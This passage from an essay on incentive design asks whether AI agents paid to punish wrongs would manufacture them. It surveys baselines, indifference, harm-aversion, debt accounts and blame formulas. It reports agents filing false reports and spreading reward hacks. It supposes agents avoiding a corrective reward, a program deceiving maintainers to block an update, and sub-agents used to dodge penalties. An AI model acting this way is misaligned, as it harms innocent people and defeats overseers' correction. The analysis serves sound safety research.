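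*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a thief-taker's situation. Agents competed in three simulated settings: marketing products on social media, running rival chatbot services and fishing in a shared lake. Each agent could report others for breaking the rules, and any report removed its target from the competition. Half the agents came from a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. In the marketing and chatbot settings, those agents filed many false reports, and honest agents disappeared nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because each agent gained from removing rivals who were overfishing.

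False reports are fabricated guilt. Ye and Steinhardt's most consistent defence was to check reports and to give each reporter a reliability score:

(2 + accurate reports) / (3 + accurate reports + penalties)

Each false report adds a larger penalty than the one before. In a version where the penalties are 3, 6, 9 and so on, a new reporter's score starts at 2/3 and falls to 1/3 after one false report and to 1/6 after two. The system gives less weight to reports from agents with low scores.

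The same scoring would reward an agent for inducing a rival to break the rules. If an agent persuaded a rival to post a deceptive advertisement and then reported it, the report would be accurate, the rival would be eliminated, and the reporter's score would rise to 3/4. The agents could send private messages, so this may have been possible, but Ye and Steinhardt mention only rare attempts to threaten competitors or to get other agents to file reports.

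Agents can lead each other into violations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes teams of coding agents whose members rarely cheated when working alone. After an automated check accepted one agent's cheat, the others began to copy it. The study did not examine rewards for punishing cheating.

No published experiment yet seems to include agents that both earn rewards for punishing and can tempt one another. Such an experiment would not be hard to build. A researcher could add an action to Köster and colleagues' game that deducts 5 points from the agent using it and places a taboo berry in front of another agent. Punishing the other agent brings a net gain of 15 points, so tempting it would raise the tempter's expected score whenever the other agent had more than a one-in-three chance of eating the berry and then being punished.

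### Paying only for wrongs that would have happened anyway

An obvious way to remove the incentive to manufacture wrongdoing is to reward an agent for punishing a wrong only if the wrong would have happened without the agent. The course of events without the agent is its *counterfactual baseline*. American courts ask a similar question when they consider a defendant's predisposition, but a programmer has to specify exactly which course of events to use as the baseline.

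Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared several baselines. They wanted to stop agents from causing unnecessary damage, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest route across a room. At each step, their agent receives

r − βd

where r is the reward for its task, d measures how far the actual state of the world is from the baseline state, and β sets how much that difference matters. They considered three baselines:

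- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything it actually did except its latest action.

The starting-state baseline made some agents interfere with other people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, they took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would have been irreversible. The inaction baseline caused a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. An agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems.

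The stepwise baseline handles punishment worse than the inaction baseline does. Suppose Alan will steal no matter what the agent does, and Beth will steal only if the agent tempts her. The agent decides whether to tempt Beth, then the thefts happen, and then the agent punishes the thieves. The baseline determines which thefts earn credit, and the agent gets 5 points for punishing each of those. Krakovna and colleagues don't discuss punishment, so the scores below are derived here from their definitions.

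| Baseline | Thefts that earn credit | Tempt Beth, punish both | Leave Beth alone, punish Alan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 10 | 5 |
| Starting state | Those committed before the agent began | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | Those that would have happened if the agent had never acted | 5 | 5 |
| Stepwise inaction | Those that would have happened without the agent's latest action | 10 | 5 |

The stepwise baseline fails because Beth has already stolen by the time the agent punishes her. Doing nothing at that moment would not undo the theft, so it counts as something that would have happened anyway. The starting-state baseline removes the gain from tempting Beth, but also any reason to punish Alan.

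Krakovna and colleagues knew that the simple stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. They therefore predict, after each action, what would follow if the agent did nothing more, and compare this with what would have followed without that action. As soon as the agent tempted Beth, these predictions, called *inaction rollouts*, would show that she was going to steal. A penalty of more than 5 points at that moment would make tempting her a net loss. But the penalty would apply only once. If the agent tempted her anyway, it would have no reason to talk her out of the theft afterwards, and would lose 5 points if it succeeded.

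The inaction baseline works better in this example, but it only makes the agent indifferent between tempting Beth and leaving her alone, since both score 5. Any small additional benefit from her theft would make tempting her the better plan. For the theft to count against the plan, the objective must subtract points for the theft itself.

Uncertainty about what Beth would have done can also give the agent a reason to tempt her. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that she would steal without temptation, and the designer gives the agent a fifth of the usual 5 points, or 1 point, whenever it punishes her. If the agent tempts her, she is certain to steal and it scores 1. If it leaves her alone, its expected score is only 0.2, so it gains 0.8 by tempting her. To correct this, the designer should keep the credit for a tempted theft at 1 point but give the full 5 for an untempted one, because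 Beth would then have stolen without the agent. The expected score is then 1 whether or not the agent tempts her.

### Where the inaction baseline fails

Two agents that both use the inaction baseline can each be rewarded for inducing a wrong because each expects the other to induce it anyway. Suppose Red and Blue each expect the other to tempt Beth if they don't do it themselves. Red can then tempt her and collect 5 points, because she would have stolen even if Red had done nothing. Blue could do the same, although Beth would not have stolen if both had done nothing.

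The designer could instead ask what would have happened if every agent that gains from punishing had done nothing. This comparison would keep real criminals active, since a sting is supposed to catch people whom those criminals would otherwise have recruited. That seems right in principle, but someone has to decide who belongs in which group, and a thief-taker who also runs a gang, as Wild did, belongs in both.

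An agent can also affect people just by being there. Krakovna and colleagues treat inaction as an agent that is switched on but does nothing, and they mention an alternative in which the agent was never switched on. Suppose staff become careless with cash after a shop installs a security robot, and a cleaner steals some. The theft would have happened even if the robot had done nothing, so under the first definition the robot earns credit for punishing a theft that its presence made possible. It earns nothing for this theft if the comparison is with a shop that has no robot.

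But suppose the robot's camera deters a second cleaner who would have stolen in a shop without a robot. The robot then visibly turns its camera to the wall, and he steals. If the baseline is a shop without the robot, the robot earns credit for tempting him, because he would have stolen anyway. It earns none if the baseline is a robot that does nothing, because the camera would still have deterred him.

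The inaction baseline also depends on good predictions. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen without them, which is possible in a small grid world but not with people. Suppose an agent earns 5 points for catching a thief, but only if the scoring system predicts that the person would have stolen without being tempted. Tempting someone always works and loses the agent 1 point. If none of 1,000 people would steal unless tempted, but the system wrongly predicts that 20 of them would, tempting people at random loses an average of 0.9 points per person. An agent that knows which 20 predictions are wrong can tempt only those people and gain 4 points from each.

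An agent may be able to cause such mistakes, much as Hussain drew violent talk from Cromitie, which judges later treated as evidence of predisposition. A prediction about Beth should therefore use only evidence the agent could not have influenced.

Over long periods, there may be no fact about what a person would have done without the agent. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this field, points out that lifting a finger can slightly change the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds and so produce a different person. If an agent has been at work for twenty years, many of the eighteen-year-olds it meets would not exist if it had done nothing, so we can't sensibly ask whether one of them would still have stolen a car.

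The last problem is that the agent might have been able to stop Alan. If it stops him, there is no theft to punish and it scores 0, but if it waits and punishes him, it scores 5. A preventable wrong would have happened without the agent, so the inaction baseline rewards the kind of waiting that Bennet accused police officers of.

The designer could give more points for prevention, say 6 for stopping a theft that would otherwise have happened. But the agent could then stop Alan in the morning, collect the 6 points, and tempt him into the same theft in the afternoon. Since Alan would have stolen if the agent had done nothing, the agent gets another 5 points for punishing him. This is much like rescuing the vase and putting it back on the belt. The designer could remove this gain by waiting until the end of the day and rewarding prevention only if Alan has still not stolen anything.

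### Indifference to guilt

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot in almost the same position as the cash-box official. The robot works at a concert, first at the door and later at the bar. At the door it should give wristbands only to people old enough to drink. At the bar it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one.

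Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates age two times in three. The robot can ask for identification, but it loses 1 point each time it does. Humans check 1 per cent of guests, and the robot loses 1 point if they find that it made the wrong decision. The robot can expect about 0.50 points per guest if it gives wristbands to everyone who looks old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. It therefore has an incentive to give everybody a wristband at the door, because this creates customers from whom it will profit at the bar.

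Armstrong and O'Rourke offer several ways to prevent this. With the *policy counterfactual*, the robot's reward for a drink depends on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification, not on whether the guest actually has one. Nothing the robot does at the door can change that, so it goes back to serving only people it believes are adults.

For punishment, the obvious default policy is to leave people alone, which gives something close to the inaction baseline. Applied literally, however, this would replace actual guilt with hypothetical guilt. If the agent talked Alan out of stealing, he would still count as guilty because he would have stolen by default, and the agent would earn 5 points for punishing an innocent man. The designer can prevent this by requiring Alan to be guilty in both the actual and the default course of events, but the agent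 then has a reason to make sure that he steals.

The *causal counterfactual* makes the reward depend on related events that the agent can't influence. In the concert example, drinks affect the score only when a human has checked the guest's age. A similar rule for punishment might reward the agent only for punishing wrongs that people committed before the agent could affect them. That would be safe, but like the starting-state baseline, it would give the agent no reason to punish later wrongs.

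Another method, *effective disbelief*, makes an agent act as if some event could never happen. In the concert example, the event is that no human checks the guest. The designer gives the robot the same reward in every unchecked case. Its choices can then affect its score only in checked cases, so it behaves as if humans checked everybody.

This would suit an agency that can review only a few of its stings. If an auditor reviews one sting in a hundred, and a sting that induces a wrong scores 3 points when unreviewed and −10 when reviewed, the expected score is 2.87, so the agent gains by tempting people. If all unreviewed stings instead score the same as doing nothing, only the −10 matters, and the agent loses by tempting people. The agent must not be able to influence which cases the auditor picks, and the auditor has to recognize an induced wrong, but nobody needs to predict what the targets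 of the unreviewed stings would have done.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a *corrective reward* for an agent that moves from one task to another. When the robot leaves the door for the bar, the correction subtracts all the reward it now expects from the bar, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. Suppose an agent patrols in the morning and punishes in the afternoon. At noon the correction subtracts the points it expects from punishing, which are 10 if it tempted Beth and 5 if it left her alone. The total is zero in both cases, and also if it stopped Alan, so unlike the inaction baseline, this method gives the agent no reason to let him steal. The agent still punishes thieves in the afternoon, because the correction is already fixed and each punishment adds 5 points.

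The method doesn't cover anyone the agent tempts after noon. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that the agent has no incentive to keep the correction, because deleting it would bring neither gain nor loss in expectation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a related weakness in a simple scheme that compensates an agent for being shut down. If the compensation matches only what the agent expects once it has reached the shutdown button, the agent may still gain by avoiding the button. A punishing agent might similarly try to avoid the noon correction.

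### Guilt as a means, and guilt as a harm

A designer can change how the agent evaluates its plans instead of adjusting the payment. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) label some features of the world *delicate*, meaning that the agent should not use them as a means to its goals. In their simplest example, a person is standing on a short path beside a river. The agent can take a longer path for a small reward, or push the person into the water and take the short one. An ordinary optimizer pushes the person. Their agent calculates the value of each plan as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing appears to gain nothing and the agent takes the longer path.

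For punishment, the delicate feature would be whether each person is guilty. The agent would evaluate every plan as if Beth stayed honest and Alan stole, so tempting Beth would not raise the expected score and stopping Alan would not lower it. The second result is an improvement on the inaction baseline. The agent could still respond to events it did not plan. If Beth stole for her own reasons, it could punish her, just as the agent by the river can take the short path when it finds it clear.

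The method removes the agent's motive to entrap Beth, but gives it no reason to avoid making her guilty by accident. If leaving cash on her desk saved the agent a walk to the safe, it would leave the cash there, because its calculation treats her honesty as fixed. It might then punish her for taking the money.

Richens and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, count such effects as a cost. An agent with their objective maximizes

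U − λh

where U is the ordinary value of the outcome, h is the harm compared with what would have happened under a default action, and λ is how strongly the agent avoids causing harm. One of their examples is an agent that manages a woman's investments. An agent that merely dislikes risk can't distinguish losses it causes from losses that would have happened anyway, whereas a harm-averse agent can.

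Suppose punishing a thief is worth 5 and harms the thief by 3, each theft harms its victim by 4, and λ is 1. If the default is to do nothing, punishing Alan scores 5 − 3 = 2, because his victim would have suffered anyway. Tempting and punishing Beth scores 5 − 3 − 4 = −2, so the agent leaves her alone. But if the theft is a sting with no real victim, Beth's case also scores 2. Raising λ doesn't help, because it lowers both scores equally, so an agent too harm-averse to punish Beth wouldn't punish Alan either.

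A different default solves this. If the default is to punish thieves but never tempt anyone, Alan would have been punished anyway, so his punishment no longer counts as harm and scores the full 5. Beth would have stayed free, so her punishment counts as harm, and any λ above 5/3 makes tempting her a loss. The method therefore works if the designer has already described how a decent official would behave.

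### A debt account

Most of the methods above require knowing what would have happened otherwise. A debt account can work without this knowledge. The agent loses points whenever somebody commits a wrong, and regains at most the same number when the offender is punished. For example, it might lose 5 points for every theft, whoever caused it, and regain at most 5 when the thief is punished.

| Scoring rule | Tempt Beth, punish both | Leave Beth alone, punish Alan | Leave Beth alone, ignore Alan's theft | Leave Beth alone, stop Alan |
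|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt account repaying 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Debt account repaying 4 | −2 | −1 | −5 | 0 |

If punishment repays a theft in full, the agent gains nothing by tempting Beth or by letting Alan steal. If it repays only 4, the agent loses by doing either, so its best course is to stop Alan and leave Beth alone. Once a theft has happened, the agent still gains 4 by punishing the thief. As in the version of Campbell's formula that peaks at zero, punishment can reduce a deficit but never produce a surplus.

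The idea is related to a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 about *shaping*, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards to help it learn. The cash-box official's score has the same flaw as the extra rewards that other researchers had given a simulated bicycle rider. The rider gained points for moving towards a goal without losing any for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

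Ng, Harada and Russell showed that extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged if they have the form

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ assigns a number, called a potential, to each state of the world, and γ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. For a debt account, let Φ be −5 for each unpunished theft. If we add up the discounted rewards over T steps, all the potentials in the middle cancel, leaving

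γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

An agent that arranges a theft and punishes it before the end therefore adds zero to its total. Naiff and Goel describe a measure of an agent's impact whose intermediate terms cancel in the same way, so it depends only on the final state and its baseline.

The theorem also shows that the agent has no reason to punish anyone if the designer cancels all debts at the end by setting the final potential to zero. The same is true if the agent runs forever, because discounting shrinks the final term to nothing. Subtracting 5 points when a theft happens and adding 5 when the thief is punished avoids this problem, but no longer fits the theorem's exact form. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps between the theft and the punishment, the later 5 points are worth about 4.5 at the time of the theft. The agent therefore loses about half a point by arranging a theft and then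 punishing it, and does better to punish an existing thief quickly than to wait.

The account also handles the case of Red and Blue, because each loses 5 points when Beth steals, whichever of them tempted her, so neither can gain by pointing to the other. The shop's robot would lose points for thefts caused by its presence. Nobody has to estimate whether a theft would have happened anyway.

A debt account works only if it debits an agent for every wrong the agent might later be rewarded for punishing. Naiff and Goel discuss a similar loophole in penalties meant to stop an agent from gaining power, where the agent can create a second agent that the penalties don't cover and let it gain the power instead. Likewise, an agent debited only for wrongs it personally encouraged could create a second program to do the tempting. Separate accounts for a police force and its prosecutors would have the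 same flaw if the police were debited for the thefts and the prosecutors were credited for punishing them.

Deducting points from an agent's score for every wrong has drawbacks. An official who can choose where to work will prefer a quiet district, because some thieves elsewhere will escape and the points deducted for their thefts will never be restored. An agent may also prevent thefts by locking up anyone who might commit one, unless its objective counts that as a harm too. If a theft does 30 units of harm, but the objective deducts only 5 points and restores them when the thief is punished, arranging and punishing a theft scores zero while leaving the world much worse off. The agent would then do it for any small advantage, such as a chance to test new equipment. Deducting the full 30 and restoring only part of it would prevent this.

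The account also gives the agent a reason to hide thefts it can't solve, since it loses no points for a theft that nobody records. And it does not discourage fabricated guilt. If Alan escapes, the agent can recover 5 points by convicting an innocent person of his theft, as long as the scoring system accepts the verdict. Adding a reliability score like the one Ye and Steinhardt tested could penalize false accusations, but only those that somebody detects.

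## Aquinas's rule against inducing sin and its modern forms

A debt account counts every theft against an agent, even those it had nothing to do with. A much older rule restricts only the agent's own part in other people's wrongs. The theologian Thomas Aquinas stated it in the thirteenth century, in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether it is lawful to borrow money under a condition of usury*. Usury meant lending money at interest. Aquinas thought it was a sin, so borrowing at interest seemed to help the lender sin.

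Aquinas writes that "it is by no means lawful to induce a man to sin", but that we may use another person's sin for a good end. Someone in need may borrow from a professional usurer who is ready to lend, but may not talk anybody into lending at interest. Aquinas cites Augustine, who held that a person may rely on another person's oath by false gods for a good purpose, but may not persuade him to swear it. A man caught by thieves may also save his life by showing them where his property is, although they sin by taking it.

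A judge who sentences a thief uses an existing wrong in this sense, and adds C − P. The official who tempts the clerk induces a wrong, which the rule forbids however large C is. Aquinas says that even God uses all sin for some good. This is a weaker claim than Edwards's view that God decrees sin.

### Willing lenders and lenders without money

One objection is that the borrower gives the usurer an occasion to sin. Aquinas replies that the borrower gives him an occasion only to lend, and that the usurer's own malice leads him to sin. He adds that a borrower in need doesn't have to refrain from borrowing, because the lender sins from malice and not from weakness or ignorance. This suggests that weakness could be a reason to refrain, and the clerk with debts is weak rather than malicious.

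Aquinas also considers people who deposit money with a usurer. They may leave money with him for safekeeping if he has other means of practising usury, but if he has none, they give him the material for his sin and share his guilt. Judge Posner drew much the same line in *Hollingsworth*. Pickard was willing to launder money but had no customers until a customs agent brought him cash, so Aquinas would probably say that the agent shared his guilt.

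Aquinas's rule may not permit even a sting on a willing dealer. He excuses someone who borrows from a usurer partly because the borrower wants the loan and not the interest. An officer who buys heroin to prosecute the seller, however, wants the sale to be a crime. An optimizer with a desert term, which rewards deserved punishment, has a similar incentive.

Jeffrey Howard defends a broader, modern version of the rule, a duty not to foreseeably make other people more likely to act wrongly. Borrowing from a professional usurer seems to violate this duty, since he can't charge interest on a loan nobody takes. Howard bases the duty on respect for people's capacity to reason about right and wrong and act on their conclusions. *Against Jeffrey Howard on Entrapment* accepts that we owe this capacity respect, but denies that this supports such a broad duty. The duty seems too broad as stated, because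 a shop that puts its goods on open shelves foreseeably makes shoplifting more likely.

### Nozick's constraints

Aquinas's rule is agent-relative, since it concerns only the sins a person induces. Robert Nozick made the difference between such rules and agent-neutral goals central to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, A can stop W from murdering three people only by killing B, who has done nothing to provoke it. Nozick holds that A may not kill B, even though doing so would reduce the number of murders. He calls such a rule a *side constraint*, because it limits what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing murders.

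The alternative is what Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, it treats the non-violation of rights as part of the good to be maximized. Under this view, A should kill B.

Critics find constraints paradoxical. They argue that if killing is wrong because its results are bad, three killings must be worse than one. Nozick rejects the premise. He thinks people have separate lives, and that one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. Sacrificing B uses him for other people's benefit. The clerk could make a similar complaint if an official tempted him so that his punishment would improve the world.

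However, Nozick's constraints mainly forbid aggression, such as killing, assault and enslavement, and an official who leaves out a cash box uses no force. A rule against tempting the clerk could still be a constraint of Nozick's kind, but it would need a further right not to be led into wrongdoing, which Nozick does not supply.

### Kagan's duties

A retributivist who prefers duties to sums might hope that duties about desert would protect the clerk. Kagan (2022), in *Deontological Desert*, works out what such duties could be, although he is not a deontologist himself. He counts twelve candidates and examines four, each of which we would owe to particular people:

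1. Bring people as close as possible to the level of well-being they deserve.
2. Bring people closer to what they deserve in comparison with others.
3. Do not move anyone further from the level they deserve.
4. Do not make anyone worse off in terms of comparative desert.

The comparative duties concern fairness between people. If Ari and Becca both deserve 100, but Ari has 105 and Becca has 110, Becca has an unfair advantage, even though both have more than they deserve. Deontologists usually hold that the negative duties, 3 and 4, outweigh the positive ones.

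Kagan takes each person's virtue or vice as given. If an optimizer can change it, the duties have strange results. Suppose the clerk deserves 100 and has 100. If the official tempts him into a theft that lowers what he deserves to 90, the clerk has 10 more than he deserves, so the official has arguably broken the third duty. But suppose an innocent prisoner deserves 100 and has only 20. Corrupting him until he deserves 20 would close the gap, and the first duty would seem to require it.

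A deontologist can reply that these duties are about changing people's well-being to fit their desert, not the reverse. That is surely what most people mean by giving someone what he deserves. But on this reading, tempting the clerk doesn't break the third duty either, so a separate rule like Aquinas's is still necessary.

The duties are no better at ruling out creating wrongdoers. Kagan describes a "hard line" on which we wrong people by creating them unless they will get exactly what they deserve. Campbell's copy of Hitler would pass this test if its makers punished it exactly as much as it deserved. A hard line on the fourth duty might forbid making the copy, because people who don't have what they deserve would be at a disadvantage compared with it, but the same rule would forbid creating almost anyone.

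### A ban or a penalty

Let V be the ordinary value of a plan, including its desert term, and let n be the number of wrongs the agent induces by carrying it out. A designer could write Aquinas's rule as an absolute ban:

choose the plan with the highest V among those with n = 0

or as a penalty of λ for each induced wrong:

choose the plan with the highest V − λn

A penalty λ prevents someone from inducing a wrong in order to punish it only if λ is greater than the gain from doing so. With the values used earlier for pressure on a target (W = 10, P = 6, H = 0 and C = 18), the gain is 2, so any λ above 2 is enough. But if W, P and C all grow in proportion to the seriousness of the wrong, as on Hurka's view, the gain grows too and eventually exceeds any fixed λ.

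| Seriousness of the wrong | Gain without a penalty | Gain with λ = 20 | Gain with a penalty of half of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −18 | −3 |
| 5 times as serious | 10 | −10 | −15 |
| 10 times as serious | 20 | 0 | −30 |
| 15 times as serious | 30 | +10 | −45 |

A fixed penalty deters the optimizer from arranging petty wrongs but not very serious ones. A penalty proportional to W solves this problem, but it still fails if the gain can grow while W stays the same, as when an audience benefits from watching the punishment. If C is zero and each spectator gains 1, even a λ of 1,000 isn't enough once 1,017 people watch.

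No gain can outweigh a ban on inducing wrongdoing, but the ban also applies when inducing a wrong would prevent a disaster. It would forbid persuading an honest guard to take a bribe and unlock the gate of a burning factory, even if that were the only way to get a hundred workers out. Nozick left open whether constraints hold when breaking one would avoid "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses him of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". If the separateness of persons gives them only some protection against being used, that supports counting heavily against inducement rather than banning it.

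Kagan notes that a moderate deontologist can give a prohibition a threshold, above which enough good justifies breaking it. For a single wrong, a threshold of 1,000 works like a λ of 1,000, so a large enough desert term could exceed it too. The designer can avoid this by counting only goods other than desert towards the threshold. The workers' lives would then justify bribing the guard, but the value of punishing him afterwards could never help justify it.

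### Hiring or building a tempter

An agent might try to get around either rule by having somebody else do the tempting. If an official hires Dan to tempt the clerk, the ban already applies, because the official has induced Dan to do wrong. The penalty, however, may be too weak. Suppose the official scores 3 for each person punished, λ is 5, and the penalty applies only to hiring Dan. If both Dan and the clerk are punished, the official's total is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. Jonathan Wild did something similar when he handed over members of his own gang for the reward. Applying the penalty to the clerk's theft as well reduces the official's total to 3 + 3 − 5 − 5 = −4.

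If the official builds a program to do the tempting, there may be no second wrongdoer, so the rule must count wrongs induced by the program as his. Splitting the blame between him and the program would be a mistake. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) proposes measuring the blame of a whole group and dividing it among the members using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages how much each member contributes. If the official and the program are both necessary for the theft, each gets half the blame. The official's penalty is then 2.5 for a theft that earns him 3. If he used ten programs that were all necessary, his penalty would be only about 0.45. This division may be fair among people who each answer for their share, but the shares assigned to the programs take away nothing the official cares about.

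Ordinary judgments of blame don't provide a reliable rule either. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) holds that when one person tells another to harm a third, people usually treat the first as the villain and the second as a tool. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when a human and an AI both intended the harm, participants attributed more of the causation to the human, even if the human was further from the harm. But when the two agents were parts of one AI system, participants attributed more to the part closer to the harm. If penalties followed those judgments, an AI system could reduce the penalty on its planning component by having another component do the tempting.

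### Standing by

An agent that lets a wrong develop has not induced anything, so n is zero and neither formula restrains it. With C at 18, the agent gains 2 more by letting a preventable wrong happen and punishing it than by preventing it. Aquinas's rule has the same gap as the inaction baseline, because an officer who waited for a young pickpocket to become a burglar could say he was only making use of another's sin.

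The designer could add a second, smaller penalty for each wrong the agent could easily have prevented. In this example, that penalty would have to be more than 2. An absolute ban on standing by would be much harder to follow, since anyone with limited time lets some preventable wrongs happen.

### One now or five later

Suppose a program that runs stings learns that tomorrow's update will remove its restrictions, and that it will then tempt five people into crimes. It can stop the update only by persuading an honest technician to falsify a report. Under the penalty, the program loses λ for inducing one wrong and 5λ for inducing five, so it corrupts the technician. The ban as written doesn't determine what the program should do, because every available plan has an n of at least 1.

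Under a ban that applies only to what the agent does now, the program would have to leave the technician alone. This is closer to Nozick's idea, since the technician may not be used to benefit the other five. Kagan likewise expects deontologists to say that it is wrong to make one person worse off than she deserves, even to prevent more violations of the same duty.

The ban on present acts seems better for an agent whose predictions nobody can check. The program's prediction may be wrong, and a program that deceives its maintainers whenever it expects to do worse things later is dangerous. Many people will still see obeying the ban as staying innocent while five others go to prison, and the case for corrupting the technician would be much stronger if the program could be certain about the five.

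The two formulas also differ when other people would induce the five wrongs. If each theft lowers V by 30, inducing one theft to prevent five raises V by 120. An agent with a λ of 20 would induce the theft, but an agent under the ban would not.

### Foreseen wrongs

A new tax will lead some people to cheat who would never have cheated otherwise. The government foresees this but doesn't want it. If n includes every wrong that would not have happened without the agent's action, the ban forbids the tax, and it would forbid most new laws for the same reason.

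A penalty is more flexible than an absolute ban. If the tax is worth 10,000 after subtracting the harm of evasion, and 100 people evade it, a penalty of λ = 20 per evader reduces its value to 8,000, and the government can still impose it. So a penalty can use a broad definition of "induce", but an absolute ban is workable only with a narrow one.

### What counts as inducing

Lawyers call the broad definition *but-for causation*. A narrower one requires intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test that applies to software. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as willing to take another action that was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. If he could get the money without a fire, he wouldn't light one, so he intends to get the money.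 He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

By this test, the official intends the clerk's theft, but the government doesn't intend tax evasion. A desert term can turn a side effect into an intended one. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for saving itself a walk by leaving cash on Beth's desk, and Beth is certain to steal the cash. If the agent gets nothing for punishing her, it intends only to save the walk. If it gets 3 points for punishing her, its plan is worth 4 points. Another action would then be just as good only if it also produced the theft, so the agent intends both to save the walk and to produce the theft.

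Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had earlier defined blame as a matter of degree. They compare what the agent did with each alternative and calculate

δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the agent's action made the bad outcome than the alternative would have, and is never less than zero. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest result across all the alternatives.

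If tempting Beth raises the chance that she steals from 20 to 100 per cent, and leaving her alone costs nothing, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.8. The formula also applies to standing by. If an agent could certainly have stopped Alan's theft at a cost of 2, and N is 10, its blameworthiness for doing nothing is also 0.8. The formula includes cost because we don't usually blame a man for refusing to give up his life to save someone else's.

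The probabilities can be those a careful person would assign, rather than the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that we would not judge a drunk driver by how safe he thought he was. Similarly, an official who was sure the clerk would have stolen anyway could face a penalty based on what a careful official would have believed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness handles backup plans poorly. In a case from Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, a man named Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Jones is certain of this, the definition gives him zero blameworthiness for the death, although he caused and intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and compare Jones to a voter whose candidate the army would have installed anyway.

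Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, considers two assassins who are each sure that the other will shoot. Neither makes the death more likely, so an approach based only on that test holds nobody responsible, which he calls unacceptable. He adds a second test, under which an agent that can't make the outcome less likely is still responsible if it could have made itself less likely to be the cause. His measure of the degree of responsibility counts the two tests separately, and a number α sets the weight of the second.

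Suppose Red tempts Beth, certain that Blue would otherwise have tempted her. The table applies the four definitions to this case and three others.

| Case | But-for causation | Intention (Ward and colleagues) | Blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | Responsibility (Beckers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official tempts an honest clerk | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Red tempts Beth, certain that Blue otherwise would | No | No | 0 | Yes |
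| A government's new tax leads someone to cheat | Yes | No | Up to 1, depending on cost | Yes |
| Prince Albert keeps quiet about Francis's pistol | Only if silence counts as an act | Yes | Up to 1, depending on cost | Yes |

Red doesn't intend the theft under Ward and colleagues' test, because he believes it will happen whatever he does. He may intend only to be the one who collects the evidence. Beckers's definition is the only one of the four that covers Red, and under it his penalty is αλ instead of the full λ. With α at 0.1 and λ at 20, he would lose 2 points for a theft that earned him 5, so α must also be large enough for the penalty to outweigh his gain.

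Any ban that depends on intention has a further weakness, because whether someone counts as intending a result can change with how the designer describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will stop only if it hits a man. If the model treats being hit and dying as separate events, the person who diverts the trolley intends the man to be hit but not to die. An official who is paid for convictions could similarly intend the clerk to take the money without intending him to be guilty. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that one textbook calls the search for a formal definition of intention "the road to hell", and that researchers still don't agree on one.

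### Punishing a wrong one has induced

If the agent breaks the rule and the clerk steals, one view is that the agent may still punish him. As Tunick notes, some people think retributivists can't support an entrapment defence, because they ask only whether the lawbreaker deserves punishment. *The Government Beguiled Me* describes an argument that the lack of a defence for people tempted by private individuals also supports this view. Kagan's first duty, to give people what they deserve, has no exception for whoever made them deserve it. Aquinas's permission to use another's sin could also apply once the clerk has sinned, although the agent would share the guilt. With the values above, punishing the clerk now adds C − P = 12.

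The other answer is that the agent must not punish him, because the prospect of punishing was its reason to tempt him. *Entrapment Through the Lens of the Actio Libera in Causa* compares entrapment with the old legal problem of people who contrive a defence for themselves, for example by provoking an attack so that they can kill in self-defence. The official similarly contrives the guilt that would justify the punishment. If he can never punish a wrong he has induced, and nobody else does, tempting the clerk only adds W and H. Tempting him is then not worthwhile for any value of C, whereas a large enough C could outweigh any fixed λ.

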